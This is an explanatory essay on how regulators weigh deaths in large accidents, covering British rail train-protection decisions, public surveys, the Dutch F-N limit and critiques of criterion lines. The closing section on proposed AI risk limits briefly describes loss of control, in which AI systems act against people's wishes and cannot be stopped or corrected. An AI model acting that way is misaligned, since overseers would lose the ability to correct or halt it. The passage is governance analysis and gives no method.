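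While ministers were considering automatic train protection, British Rail adopted two values for preventing a death. For accidents in which people had substantial control, such as a fall from a platform, it used the road figure, then about £715,000. For risks that affected large numbers of people with little or no control, or that were already high, it used £2 million, about 2.8 times as much. That multiplier came from a study directed by David Ball of the University of East Anglia, in which experienced decision-makers judged how much six factors should count. One was the potential for catastrophe, and the others were lack of control, dread, blame on the railway, unfamiliarity, and benefits going to people who did not bear the risk.

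The multiplier therefore covered much more than the number of deaths, and it was the same for every qualifying accident, however large. Under HSE's exponent of 1.4 for chemical sites, an accident that kills 13 people gets a similar weight, and larger accidents get more.

### Automatic train protection and its cheaper alternative

British Rail's trials showed that Automatic Train Protection (ATP) worked but was very expensive. In March 1995, the transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, decided against fitting it to the whole network. He told Parliament that the accidents it would prevent caused about 3% of deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides, and that its costs "far outweigh the benefits" (Hansard, 1995). He also mentioned a project to make the existing warning system brake trains that approached a red signal too fast. This became the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS),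 which acts only at certain places instead of monitoring the train continuously.

*Evaluating train protection systems* (Riddington, Beck and Cowie, 2004) reports that Railtrack, the company that took over the tracks, expected TPWS to prevent about 65% of accidents caused by trains passing red signals, at about 20% of the cost of ATP. The table gives Evans's later estimates for both systems over twenty years. The last two rows show how the result changes with the value of preventing a fatality.

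| | ATP (1994) | TPWS (2002) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | £482 million | £550 million |
| Value of deaths and injuries prevented | £25 million | £59 million |
| Value of damage and disruption prevented | £32 million | £40 million |
| Benefit per £1 spent, at the road value | 12p | 18p |
| Benefit per £1 spent, at 2.8 times the road value | 21p | 37p |
| Value per death at which benefits would equal costs | £14 million | £11 million |

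The two columns are not directly comparable, because Evans discounted future costs and benefits for ATP but not for TPWS, and thought the 1994 cost figure for ATP was too low. For TPWS, £59 million represents about 47 deaths prevented, with injuries counted as fractions of a death. For ATP, £25 million represents 32 deaths prevented after discounting at 8% a year, or about 65 before discounting if they were spread evenly over the twenty years.

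Neither system's benefit matched its cost, even at the higher value, but the ALARP duty can require a measure that costs more than its benefit. Jones-Lee and Spackman report a rule of thumb among rail inspectors that the cost could be up to three times the benefit where individual risk was low but there was some societal risk. TPWS would fail this test at the road value, where it cost 5.6 times its benefit, but pass at 2.8 times that value, where the ratio fell to 2.7. ATP would still fail, with a ratio of 4.7. The 2.8 multiplier could have decided whether the ALARP duty required TPWS, but the inspectors' limit of three also allows for societal risk, so using both counts some of the same concern twice.

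Nobody had to settle the legal case, because regulations made TPWS compulsory. The government laid them before Parliament on 10 August 1999 (Hansard, 2000), two years after a collision at Southall in west London killed seven people and eight weeks before one at nearby Ladbroke Grove killed 31. Both followed a train passing a red signal. HSE's assessment of the regulations used £2.65 million per death (Hansard, 2002). By 2002 the industry's higher value had reached £3.46 million, while the road value was £1.14 million at 2000 prices.

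Evans adds that railways adopt such measures partly because managers and ministers find it very hard to leave a known risk in place once a device exists that would remove it, particularly if the victims would be passengers who had done nothing wrong. The United States went further than Britain after a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people in 2008. Congress ordered a form of ATP whose safety benefits were worth about 5 cents per dollar spent.

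Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain* reported that in March 2001 a joint inquiry by Lord Cullen and John Uff called for full automatic train protection (ATP) by 2008 on routes where trains ran faster than 160 km/h. But the railway was already installing the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which left fewer accidents for ATP to prevent. A cross-industry report in 2002 estimated that an accelerated programme would cost £75 million per life saved, and the government accepted the argument for delay.

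The railway finished installing TPWS in 2003, and Evans's list shows no fatal accident between then and the end of 2019 that ATP would have prevented. TPWS may not be the only reason. In the end-of-1999 edition of *Fatal train accidents on Britain's main line railways*, Evans forecast 26 fatal accidents from 2000 to 2024 without TPWS and about 14 with it. There were five, so the railway also became safer for other reasons. The last, at Talerddig, happened on slippery rails on a line with a modern European form of ATP.

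### Asking the public about large accidents

After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground commissioned research on how much to spend on safety. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes ran the main survey in early 1994 and published it in 1995. They held 30 discussion groups with about 220 people in total, all of whom used both the Underground and cars. Participants discussed the issues together but answered the main questions individually.

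Only 20% of respondents agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% disagreed. Respondents also compared two safety schemes with the same cost, each of which would prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years. One scheme would prevent them in large accidents and the other in small ones. Of the respondents, 46% chose the small-accident scheme, 23% chose the large-accident scheme, and 31% thought they were equally good.

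The researchers then asked people with a preference how much the number of small accidents prevented would have to change for the schemes to seem equally good. For example, someone who wanted twice as many deaths prevented in small accidents as in large ones valued a death in a large accident twice as much. On average, they valued a death in a large accident at 0.98 times one in a small accident.

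Jones-Lee and colleagues later decided that a simple average of such ratios was misleading. Suppose half a group values A twice as highly as B, and the other half values B twice as highly as A. The group is evenly split, but the average ratio is 1.25 in favour of A if the analyst divides A by B, and 1.25 in favour of B if the analyst divides B by A. The revised method avoids this problem and reduces the Underground figure from 0.98 to 0.79.

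Susan Chilton and others published further studies in 2002, carried out for HSE and several government departments. In late 1998, 130 people from four areas of England and Wales compared rail safety with road safety. Only 20% thought the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to give rail priority. HSE commissioned a repeat in 2000 to see whether the Ladbroke Grove crash had changed people's minds. The new sample of 150 came from the London commuter belt and included many regular rail users, but the proportion rose only to 23%.

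In 2006 the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry body, commissioned a much larger survey, which 1,033 people answered at home and 1,957 online. Respondents chose between programmes that would each prevent ten deaths over ten years, but from different causes. The table gives the main results of all four surveys, using the revised method.

| Survey | Death being valued | Compared with | Ratio |
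|---|---|---|---|
| Underground, 1994 | Large accident | Small accident | 0.79 |
| Underground, 1994 | Small Underground accident | Road accident | 1.16 |
| Rail, 1998 | Rail accident | Road accident | 0.83 |
| Rail, 2000 | Rail accident | Road accident | 1.00 |
| Rail, 2006 | Large collision after a signal failure | One passenger in a train accident | 1.18 |
| Rail, 2006 | Large accident with a tunnel fire | One passenger in a train accident | 1.11 |
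| Rail, 2006 | Sober passenger who trips off a platform | One passenger in a train accident | 0.86 |
| Rail, 2006 | Drunk passenger who falls off a platform | One passenger in a train accident | 0.33 |

The number of people killed made little difference. The 2006 survey found a premium of at most 18% for large accidents, compared with the 180% that British Rail had added.

Dread and lack of control also had less effect than experts had assumed. People dreaded rail accidents more than road accidents, but they knew that rail accidents were much less likely. Jones-Lee and Spackman suggest that these two considerations roughly cancelled out. Even among those in the 2000 survey who travelled at least 1,000 miles a year by train, the ratio of rail to road was only 1.16.

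Blame had a much larger effect. People valued preventing the death of a drunk passenger less than 40% as much as preventing the death of a sober one who tripped. Victims of train crashes are almost always blameless, whereas many people who die alone on the railway are trespassing. Some of the apparent public concern about large accidents may therefore be concern for innocent victims, which a multiplier based on the number of deaths would not reflect.

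### Whether to trust the surveys

Riddington and colleagues objected to a value of £1.157 million that Jones-Lee had put to the Ladbroke Grove inquiry on Railtrack's behalf. It came from a sample of only 150, and they thought it conflicted with other evidence, including studies of the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. They also cited research suggesting that people particularly want to avoid disasters and risks they cannot control. They favoured the inquiry's figure of £3.22 million and thought the value for a catastrophe should be well above Railtrack's.

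Surveys that ask people how much they would pay for safety can give unreliable answers. In a 1982 survey for the Department of Transport, over a third of those willing to pay anything offered the same amount for two different reductions in risk. A 1997 survey of 167 people produced an average value of nearly £3 million on one set of assumptions, but removing the two most extreme answers cut it to £1.26 million. The median was £460,000. The department settled on about £1 million, relying on judgement as well as measurement.

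These faults weaken the findings on large accidents less. People answering those questions compared deaths with deaths, so they did not have to put a price on a tiny change in risk. All four surveys also found little or no support for a large premium, so the result did not rest on one small sample. Jones-Lee and Spackman add that pay studies measure what people accept for taking on a risk, which is usually well above what they would pay to avoid it.

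The evidence still has gaps. Some people in the Underground survey doubted that money could prevent large accidents, because they thought the causes were unpredictable. They may have preferred the small-accident scheme for that reason, although the direct question about deaths in one accident did not mention spending. Jones-Lee and Spackman also came to distrust online surveys after one in 2007 in which over 20% of respondents rated the milder of two injuries as worse. Most of the 2006 answers were collected online, but that year's face-to-face interviews gave very similar results. The largest accident in the direct Underground question killed 30 people, so the answers are a weak guide to views on a chemical or nuclear accident that kills hundreds.

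Riddington and colleagues had a stronger point about how British Rail had estimated deaths. British Rail's 1994 report on ATP noted that the worst preventable accident, at Paisley in 1979, had killed seven people. British Rail could easily imagine an accident killing ten times as many, but knew of no way to include this in the calculation. Five years after the report, the Ladbroke Grove accident killed more than four times as many people as Paisley.

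They therefore ran a thousand simulations of 25 years of accidents between Paddington and Didcot, including rare catastrophes. ATP's benefits exceeded its costs in more than half the runs. The Southall and Ladbroke Grove crashes both happened on that line, which made the case for ATP there easier to make afterwards. But an estimate of expected deaths should include rare large accidents even if each death counts the same, and multiplying the value of every death by 2.8 is a poor way to correct for leaving them out.

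### One value for every death

HSE had stopped encouraging the higher value by July 2002, citing the research and expert evidence to the Ladbroke Grove inquiry. RSSB followed in 2003 and has since used the road value for all railway deaths. The 2006 survey recommended about 40% of that value for people who behaved irresponsibly or illegally, but RSSB kept a single figure because it doubted that it could defend a lower one in law.

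RSSB's guidance, *Taking Safe Decisions* (2008), came out of a programme to agree what "reasonably practicable" meant for the railway. According to *Railway industry guidance on managing risks* (2017), uncertainty about how to weigh costs against risks had made the industry too cautious. RSSB says a company now multiplies the expected reduction in risk by the value of preventing a fatality, then applies the gross-disproportion test.

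The official value of preventing a fatality was £1.59 million in 2009. According to its *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates*, RSSB updated its figure again around the turn of 2026 and makes it available to registered users. Raising the 2009 value in line with growth in national income per head would give a little over £2.5 million.

Evans questions whether gross disproportion should still apply to values this high. The phrase comes from a 1949 court case about a miner's death, for which his widow had received £984, or about £27,000 at 2009 prices. The modern value is about 60 times greater, so it already gives safety far more weight than the judges could have had in mind. The test remains, but a review by ORR, the rail regulator, found that companies were inconsistent in how they decided what was reasonably practicable. A year later, ORR reported better guidance, tools and training in a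 letter to the industry, *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2026).

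## Arguments over extra weight for large accidents and over criterion lines

British railways now put the same value on every death, while Dutch authorities judge chemical plants by a limit that falls a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold. Arguments over such choices often involve two separate questions. One is whether a death in a large accident should count for more than one in a small accident. The other is whether a criterion line is a sound way to judge a hazard. A regulator could count all deaths equally and still draw a line, or give large accidents extra weight without using one.

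### The price of extra weight

The economics review *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines multiple-fatality aversion by comparing hazards that have the same expected deaths but a different spread. For example, a hundred workers might each run a separate 1% risk of death every year, while another hundred share a building that has a 1% chance each year of collapsing and killing them all. Both groups lose one person a year on average, but the second group's toll in any year is either zero or a hundred. Someone with multiple-fatality aversion prefers the first case.

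Regulators who want to express this aversion usually raise the number of deaths in an accident to a power, as HSE did with its exponent of 1.4 for chemical sites. If two measures cost the same, a regulator using 1.4 would rather prevent one accident that kills 100 people than 630 accidents that kill one person each. With an exponent of 2, the regulator would rather prevent the large accident than 9,999 of the single-death accidents. Defenders of extra weight therefore have to show that something about the large accident is bad enough to outweigh hundreds or thousands of additional deaths.

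### The case for extra weight

Some of the harm from an accident grows faster than the number of victims. A region's hospitals might save most of fifty badly burned people if they arrived over a year, but only a few if they all arrived on one night. A village that loses a tenth of its residents in a day may also lose its school, its main employer and many of the people who would have looked after the bereaved. A large accident can also destroy confidence in an industry or its regulator, and the shutdowns that follow may hurt people who live far from the plant.

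Large accidents can also cost more than a company is able to pay. Rheinberger and Treich point out that limited liability weakens a firm's incentive to prevent them. A firm worth £100 million loses the same amount whether an accident does £100 million of damage or £1 billion, so it has little financial reason to make its worst accidents smaller. Compulsory insurance restores part of the incentive. The weakened incentive is a good reason for regulators to pay particular attention to large accidents, though it does not make each death in them worse.

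At the extreme, a disaster could destroy the society that would have to recover from it. The review discusses an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compares a one in a million chance of losing 200 million people with the certainty of losing 200. The expected number of deaths is 200 in both cases, but Sunstein would give priority to the first danger, because losing about two-thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. The argument is convincing for 200 million deaths, but it has little bearing on whether one accident that kills a hundred people is worse than a hundred accidents that kill one each, because the country's hospitals, courts and power stations would survive in either case.

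Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argued that accidents affect society partly as signals of future trouble. If a new kind of reactor fails in a way its designers thought impossible, people reasonably raise their estimate of the danger from every reactor of that kind, but they learn almost nothing from a coach crash on an icy road.

Supporters of extra weight sometimes use this argument, but the three psychologists drew a different conclusion from it. They thought that no formula based on the number of deaths was well enough justified to represent an accident's effect on society. A small accident with an alarming cause can matter more than a large one with a familiar cause. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time and still changed nuclear regulation across the United States, yet such a formula would give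 it a score of zero with any exponent. A warning is also partly a benefit, since people can act on it.

### The case for counting every death equally

Each victim loses a life, whether or not others die in the same accident. Someone who cares only about staying alive has no reason to prefer dying alone to dying with many others, so a regulator who gives large accidents extra weight may leave everyone less safe.

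A hypothetical town of 10,000 people can afford only one of two safety measures. The first would prevent two single deaths a year on average, lowering each resident's annual risk by 2 in 10,000. The second would prevent an accident that kills a hundred people once in a hundred years, lowering each resident's annual risk by 1 in 10,000. Every resident who thought only of their own survival would choose the first. A regulator using an exponent of 1.4 on the number of deaths would score the first at 2 and the second at 6.3, and would choose the second on their behalf. Rheinberger and Treich acknowledge that rules sensitive to the size of a disaster can reject an option that every individual prefers.

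They also note that under such rules, people whom a decision does not affect can influence the result. Suppose a rescuer can save either a person who would otherwise die alone or one of a hundred people trapped in a burning building, where the other ninety-nine will die anyway. With an exponent of 1.4, saving the person in the building counts nearly nine times as much. It is hard to see why the other ninety-nine deaths should make that person's life more valuable.

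Residents care about more than their own survival, and large accidents do harm hospitals, businesses and communities, but an analyst can often estimate that harm directly. Suppose two accidents each kill 100 people and a regulator values each death at £2 million, so the deaths count for £200 million in both cases. If one is a shipwreck that does £20 million of other damage, its total cost is £220 million. If the other is a chemical release that closes an industrial district at a cost of £1 billion, its total is £1.2 billion. An exponent on the number of deaths would give both accidents the same extra weight, although the release did fifty times as much other damage. It would also give no weight to a release that closed the district but killed nobody.

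Direct costing is also limited, because HSE had already given up trying to price every consequence of a major accident and nobody has a reliable price for lost trust. In a review for HSE, included in Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2007), *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, the economist Michael Spackman concluded that cost-benefit analysis could never capture every important consideration. But he found nothing of substance in the literature on societal concerns that reduced the role of cost-benefit analysis, and he thought analysts could include some of those concerns in it.

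Spackman also distinguished between people as users, who think about their own safety, and as citizens, who think about what society should do. The scale of an accident may matter more to them as citizens. A regulator could reasonably make some allowance for this and for harms without a price, but should be able to say what the allowance is for. A general exponent doesn't show this, and at high death tolls it produces allowances far larger than anyone has justified.

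### Keeney's conflict between fairness and avoiding catastrophe

Extra weight for large accidents can also conflict with fairness. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that a regulator who chooses by the number of deaths cannot consistently prefer both to spread risk evenly and to avoid catastrophes.

An example with two people shows why. Suppose Ann and Bob must share a risk between them, and whether one dies does not affect whether the other does.

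| | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's risk 20%, Bob's 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.2 |
| 10% each | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.2 |

Most people would call the even split fairer, but it is also the only one in which both Ann and Bob can die. The chance that both die is Ann's risk multiplied by Bob's, which for a fixed total is largest when the two risks are equal. Compared with the uneven split, the even split lowers the chance of exactly one death by two percentage points and raises the chances of no deaths and of two deaths by one point each. Anyone who accepts that exchange must think two deaths are less than twice as bad as one. Someone with multiple-fatality aversion thinks they are more than twice as bad, and so must prefer to put the whole risk on Ann.

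The proof applies only if the regulator considers only the number of deaths. British regulators avoid the contradiction by setting separate limits on individual and societal risk, so that no operator can reduce the chance of a disaster by imposing an unacceptable risk on a few people. They may still have to trade one aim off against the other.

Keeney also assumed that the individual risks were independent, which Rheinberger and Treich consider an important limitation. A cloud of gas usually threatens everyone downwind at once. Suppose a plant leaks once in 500 years and the wind is equally likely to blow east or west. If Ann and Bob both live to the east, a leak kills both of them once in 1,000 years. If they live on opposite sides, a leak kills one of them once in 500 years. Each has a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year in either case, so a planner could prevent both from dying in the same leak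 while keeping their risks equal.

The two would be unequal afterwards, since one would be dead and the other alive, and some people think this matters as well. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. If they each take a different aircraft, one will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, each has the same chance of survival and the family almost certainly avoids bereavement. For a close family, dying together may be the better of two bad outcomes, whereas an exponent above 1 implies that it is the worse.

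Survey answers vary with the question. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, asked whether society should sacrifice one unidentified person out of 100 or let each person run an independent 1% risk. Of 118 respondents, 100 chose the sacrifice, which rules out multiple deaths. When other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 people chose the gamble. They also asked how to share a scarce serum among 100 islanders, and all but one of the 53 preferred giving everyone a 10% risk of death to giving half of them a 5% risk and the other half a 15% risk.

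Of the 19 sets of results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 showed a preference for the more catastrophic option, three showed aversion to it, and three were mixed. The British railway surveys therefore fit a wider pattern. Of the three that showed aversion, one concerned nuclear accidents and another came from 22 senior French public safety officials, who might expect to take the blame for a disaster.

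These results count against the claim that the public demands extra weight, but they are weaker evidence that regulators should give less weight to large accidents. The questions were hypothetical, and few respondents had ever made such decisions. Some psychologists think people become numb to large numbers, so 1,000 deaths do not feel ten times as bad as 100. A regulator should not copy that reaction if it is only a failure of imagination.

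### The Dutch limit

The clearest official case of strong aversion to large accidents is the Dutch limit for hazardous plants, F = 0.001/N². It allows one accident killing ten or more people every 100,000 years, and one killing 1,000 or more every billion years. A line through HSE's reference point with a slope of −1 allows accidents 100 times as often at ten or more deaths and 10,000 times as often at 1,000 or more.

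The limit is less binding than these figures suggest, since the authorities can justify accepting a plant above it. According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of the same engineering textbook as *Risk Curve*, they must also explain accepting a plant below the line, so meeting the limit is not enough on its own to justify acceptance.

TU Delft attributes the steep slope to public aversion to large numbers of deaths, and describes a calculation that reproduces the limit. The calculation starts from a national criterion that a Dutch committee on flood defences proposed. Under this criterion, expected deaths a year plus three times the standard deviation of the yearly toll must not exceed 100 times a "policy factor". The factor is lower for dangers that people do not choose and that bring them little benefit. A factor of 0.03 gives a national limit of 3.

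Suppose the country has 1,000 plants, each with a yearly probability p of an accident that kills N people. The standard deviation of the national toll is about N × √(1,000p), and expected deaths are small in comparison. The criterion becomes 3 × N × √(1,000p) ≤ 3, which gives p ≤ 0.001/N². N is squared because doubling N doubles the standard deviation, and p must fall to a quarter of its value to offset that.

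The slope of −2 therefore follows from using the standard deviation to measure aversion. The calculation does not show that this is the right measure, or that three is the right multiple of it. The policy factor also looks chosen to fit the Dutch limit. The committee's examples are 0.01 for a factory and 0.1 for flooding, and a factor of 0.01 would make the limit for each plant nine times stricter than the Dutch one.

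In the slides *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj, an engineering consultant, calculates what such slopes imply in money. Høj values a death in an accident that kills one person at 7 million Swiss francs, and treats any extra weight given to larger accidents as the monetary value of their indirect harm. With a slope of −2, an accident killing 100 people would have to do about 69 billion francs of indirect harm. One killing 1,000 would have to do nearly 7 trillion, which is at least 7% of the world's yearly output. With a slope of −3, the figure for 1,000 deaths would be about 7,000 trillion, many times the world's yearly output. Høj recommends that analysts estimate the indirect harm of large accidents instead of trying to represent it with a slope.

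The Dutch line is therefore very hard to defend as a measure of how much worse large accidents are. It makes more sense as a rule about when officials owe the public a particularly good explanation.

### Judging a hazard by its worst point

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, objected to the criterion line itself. To apply the line, an assessor in effect divides the hazard's frequency by the limit at every number of deaths and finds the highest ratio. The hazard fails if that ratio is above 1, and the rest of the curve doesn't affect the result.

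This example compares two invented hazards with the line F = 0.01/N. Hazard A has one possible accident, which would kill 50 people and has a frequency of 3 in 10,000 a year. Hazard B could kill any number of people up to 1,000, and its curve, F = 0.0099/N, stays just below the line.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest ratio to the line | 1.5 | 0.99 |
| Verdict | Fails | Passes |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.015 | 0.074 |
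| Score with an exponent of 2 | 0.75 | 19.7 |

B passes and A fails, even though B would kill about five times as many people on average. Aversion to large accidents cannot explain this, because B is about 26 times worse than A with an exponent of 2. HSE's single reference point gives the same results, since F(50) is 0.0003 for A and just under 0.0002 for B. These results would make sense only to someone who cared almost entirely about whether an accident killed roughly fifty people.

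The same fault can mislead an operator choosing between safety measures. The example site, where accidents could kill 10, 60 or 300 people, passes the line 0.01/N. Its highest ratio is 0.72, at 60 deaths.

| Change at the example site | Expected deaths prevented a year | Highest ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 10-death accident | 0.005 | 0.72 |
| Halve the frequency of the 60-death accident | 0.003 | 0.60 |
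| Remove the 300-death accident | 0.006 | 0.60 |

The first measure would save more lives than the second but leave the ratio unchanged. The third would save twice as many lives as the second but lower the ratio by the same amount. An operator who wanted only to move away from the line would have no reason to remove the 10-death accident, and would choose whichever of the other two measures was cheaper.

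Evans and Verlander recommended judging a hazard by the average harm from its accidents, a rule from decision theory under which every accident contributes to the result. The measure of harm could be expected deaths or a weighted score like HSE's risk integral, and a regulator could also include the estimated cost of evacuation and lost production for each accident.

### Splitting and merging sites

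Whether a hazard meets the criterion can also depend on where the assessor draws its boundary. Suppose two companies divide hazard A between them, each owning a plant that could kill 50 people with a frequency of 1.5 in 10,000 a year. Each plant is now at three-quarters of the limit and passes, although the town beside them faces the same danger as it did from the single site, which failed the criterion.

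Any limit for each site has this weakness, including a limit on expected deaths. A regulator could remove it by adding up the allowances, so that two sites assessed together were subject to the line 0.02/N. Evans and Høj summarise a proof that criterion lines give inconsistent verdicts even then. Their example also works with the line used here. One site could kill 10 people once in 1,000 years, and another could kill 100 people once in 10,000 years. Each is exactly on the line 0.01/N, with no margin. If an assessor treats them as one system, F(10) is 0.0011 against a combined limit of 0.002, and F(100) is 0.0001 against 0.0002, so the system reaches at most 55% of its limit.

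If both accidents were one and a half times as frequent, each site would fail on its own, but the two together would pass at 83% of the limit. This happens because each site is below the limit at the number of deaths where the other exceeds it. A limit on expected deaths avoids this inconsistency. Two sites that each cause an expected 0.015 deaths a year against a limit of 0.01 would fail separately, and they would also fail together, with 0.03 against a combined limit of 0.02.

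### Whether a slope of −1 is neutral

TU Delft calls a line with a slope of −1 "risk neutral", which is correct for hazards that have only one possible accident. The line 0.01/N allows such a hazard to cause 0.01 expected deaths a year, whether the accident would kill 10 people or 1,000.

The supposedly neutral line is not neutral for hazards with several possible accidents. Suppose one plant has an accident twice in 10,000 years that always kills 60 people. Another has accidents equally often, but half of them kill 30 people and half kill 90. Both plants cause 0.012 expected deaths a year, but the first fails, at 1.2 times the limit, and the second passes, at 0.9 times the limit. The second plant is more catastrophic by Rheinberger and Treich's definition, so the plant that passes is the one that someone with multiple-fatality aversion would like less.

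The general reason is that accidents killing N or more people must together cause at least N × F(N) deaths a year. The highest value of N × F(N) therefore cannot exceed the expected deaths a year, and equals them only if every accident kills the same number. A hazard that fails the line 0.01/N must cause more than 0.01 expected deaths a year. One that passes may cause up to 0.075 if no accident can kill more than 1,000 people. Høj makes the same comparison and finds that two hazards that only just meet the line can differ 7.5-fold in expected deaths. If a hazard causes between 0.01 and 0.075 expected deaths a year, whether it passes depends on the shape of its F(N) curve.

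A steeper line corrects this only partly. On the line 0.5/N², which passes through HSE's reference point, the plant that always kills 60 people is at 1.44 times the limit. The plant that kills either 30 or 90 is at 1.62 times the limit, so the steeper line penalises the wider spread. But a plant whose accidents killed 50 or 70 people equally often would be exactly at the limit, even though its death tolls also vary more than the first plant's.

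Analysts can also disagree about whether a slope of −1 is neutral because they define neutrality differently. On a curve with that slope, accidents killing exactly 100 people contribute only about a ninth as many expected deaths as those killing exactly ten, which might look like aversion to large accidents. But each tenfold range of accident sizes, such as 10 to 100 deaths or 100 to 1,000, contributes about the same number of expected deaths, which looks neutral. A regulator who wants to count every death equally can avoid the dispute by setting a limit on expected deaths.

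### What supporters of criterion lines can reply

These objections matter less if nobody treats the line as the final decision. Spouge and Skjong suggested that shipping regulators could use F-N criteria as guidelines that encourage companies to reduce the risk of catastrophe, rather than as rigid rules. They thought this would match practice at onshore chemical plants. When a curve is close to the line, an inspector examines the risk more closely, and the ALARP duty then determines what the operator must do.

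The ALARP calculation uses expected deaths, so it ranks hazards A and B correctly. At £2 million per death, preventing all the deaths over thirty years would be worth about £0.9 million at A and £4.4 million at B. B meets the criterion but is at 99% of its limit, so its operator would also have to spend close to the largest multiple of that benefit that HSE expects.

This is a good reply when crossing the line only leads to an investigation. It does not help the operator of A, who might have to close a plant less dangerous than B because the regulator would call its risk intolerable. It also depends on inspectors enforcing the ALARP duty on societal grounds, which HSE told them not to do in its now-withdrawn guidance for chemical sites.

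Supporters could also question expected utility, the standard that Evans and Verlander applied. It is the prevailing theory of rational choice, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists attitudes to risk among four major challenges to it, so a regulator might have good reasons to reject it. The example of the two sites would still count against criterion lines, because it needs only the much weaker assumption that two sites that are each intolerable should not become tolerable merely because someone assesses them together.

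A more practical defence is that nobody knows the frequencies of the largest accidents well. With an exponent of 2, half of hazard B's score comes from accidents that kill 1,000 people, which the analyst expects about once in 100,000 years. If that frequency were ten times too high, the true score would be little more than half of 19.7. HSE's reference point is much less sensitive to such errors, because accidents that kill 1,000 people make up only a twentieth of B's expected accidents with fifty or more deaths. Expected deaths are also less sensitive, because accidents that kill 1,000 people cause about 13% of B's total.

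The defence works better for a single point than for a whole line. If an assessor checks a curve against a line at every number of deaths, the hazard fails if even one estimate is above the line, and the estimates for the largest accidents are usually the least reliable. Regulators could reduce the problem by stopping the line at the largest accident for which the evidence is reasonable and asking operators to report expected deaths alongside the curve.

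Replacing lines with a total score would not remove the uncertainty either. Bedford (2013), in *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction*, argues that uncertainty is one of the two main obstacles to ranking F-N curves. Suppose analysts are confident that the frequency of fatal accidents at one plant is 10 in 100,000 a year. For a second plant, they think the frequency is equally likely to be 1 or 19 in 100,000 a year. The average is the same, so the usual scores treat the plants alike, although many people would be more worried about the second. Bedford proposes a score with two adjustable parameters to account for such doubts, so regulators would have to agree on another number besides the exponent.

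## Proposals for numerical limits on catastrophic risk from AI

Some researchers want numerical limits on the risks of advanced AI. They have borrowed methods, and in one case a figure, from the nuclear industry. Analysts of chemical plants can start from records of burst tanks and failed valves, but advanced AI has hardly any comparable record of disasters. Nobody seems to have published a criterion line for AI on an F-N graph, and no government or developer appears to have stated how often it would tolerate AI killing large numbers of people.

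### The harms in question

The proposals mostly concern "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and two ways in which it might kill many people. In mass-casualty misuse, someone uses an AI system to help make a biological weapon, for example, or to attack the computers that run a water supply. In a loss of control, AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. The damage might range from limited harm to human extinction. According to IISD, a research institute, an international expert report on AI safety classes loss of control as a malfunction, separate from malicious use. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also separates sudden from gradual loss of control. Gradual loss would be hard to put on an F-N curve, because people might lose influence over many years without any single accident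 whose deaths an analyst could count.

### Limits on risk, capability and computing power

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out the main options, which are limits on computing power, on capability and on risk.

A limit on computing power applies to the number of calculations used to train a system. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can forecast this number before training, but it is a very rough guide to danger. A capability limit concerns what the finished system can do, such as guide a novice through making a weapon. Only a risk limit concerns the likelihood and severity of harm, as HSE's and ONR's criteria do. Koessler and colleagues cited both regulators and included an F-N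 diagram.

Britain's nuclear inspectors faced a similar choice when they replaced Principle 44's limit on releases with a count of deaths. Testers can likewise find out what an AI system can do more easily than they can predict how many people it will kill, because the death toll also depends on how many people want to misuse the system, whether they can get access to it, and how well society can defend itself.

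Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended using risk limits to set capability limits. A company would first decide how much risk was tolerable. It would then model how an AI system's capabilities could lead to harm, and find the level of capability at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards. Day to day, it would test whether its systems had reached that level. US nuclear regulators similarly use broad safety goals to decide which requirements to impose on power stations.

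A numerical risk limit would let a company treat different dangers consistently. A company that sets capability limits by intuition may be strict about cyberattacks and lax about biological weapons without noticing. Choosing the risk limit in advance also makes it harder to decide that a risk is acceptable once a valuable product is ready. It also makes companies consider likelihood, whereas in 2024 they mostly asked whether a capability could cause a disaster, not how probable that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a capability limit too strict if few people have both the means and the desire to cause harm.

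Koessler and colleagues did not recommend a numerical limit, and their survey of other industries shows why copying a limit from them would be difficult. Under British rules on transporting dangerous goods, a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year was unacceptable for accidents killing 1,000 people. The equivalent Swiss figure for fixed installations and tunnels was 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times lower.

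They also listed choices a regulator would have to make before setting a limit. A limit on harm within twelve months would not cover harm from a weapon that took three years to build. If AI adds to an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, the limit should probably apply to the increase, known as the marginal risk. But each company might then assess its new system on the basis that competitors' systems were already available, and conclude that it added almost no risk. Twenty companies could all pass this test while the total risk rose steeply. Limits for each chemical or nuclear site have a similar weakness, although their assessors don't subtract the risk from neighbouring sites.

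### Russell's number and the estimates it answers

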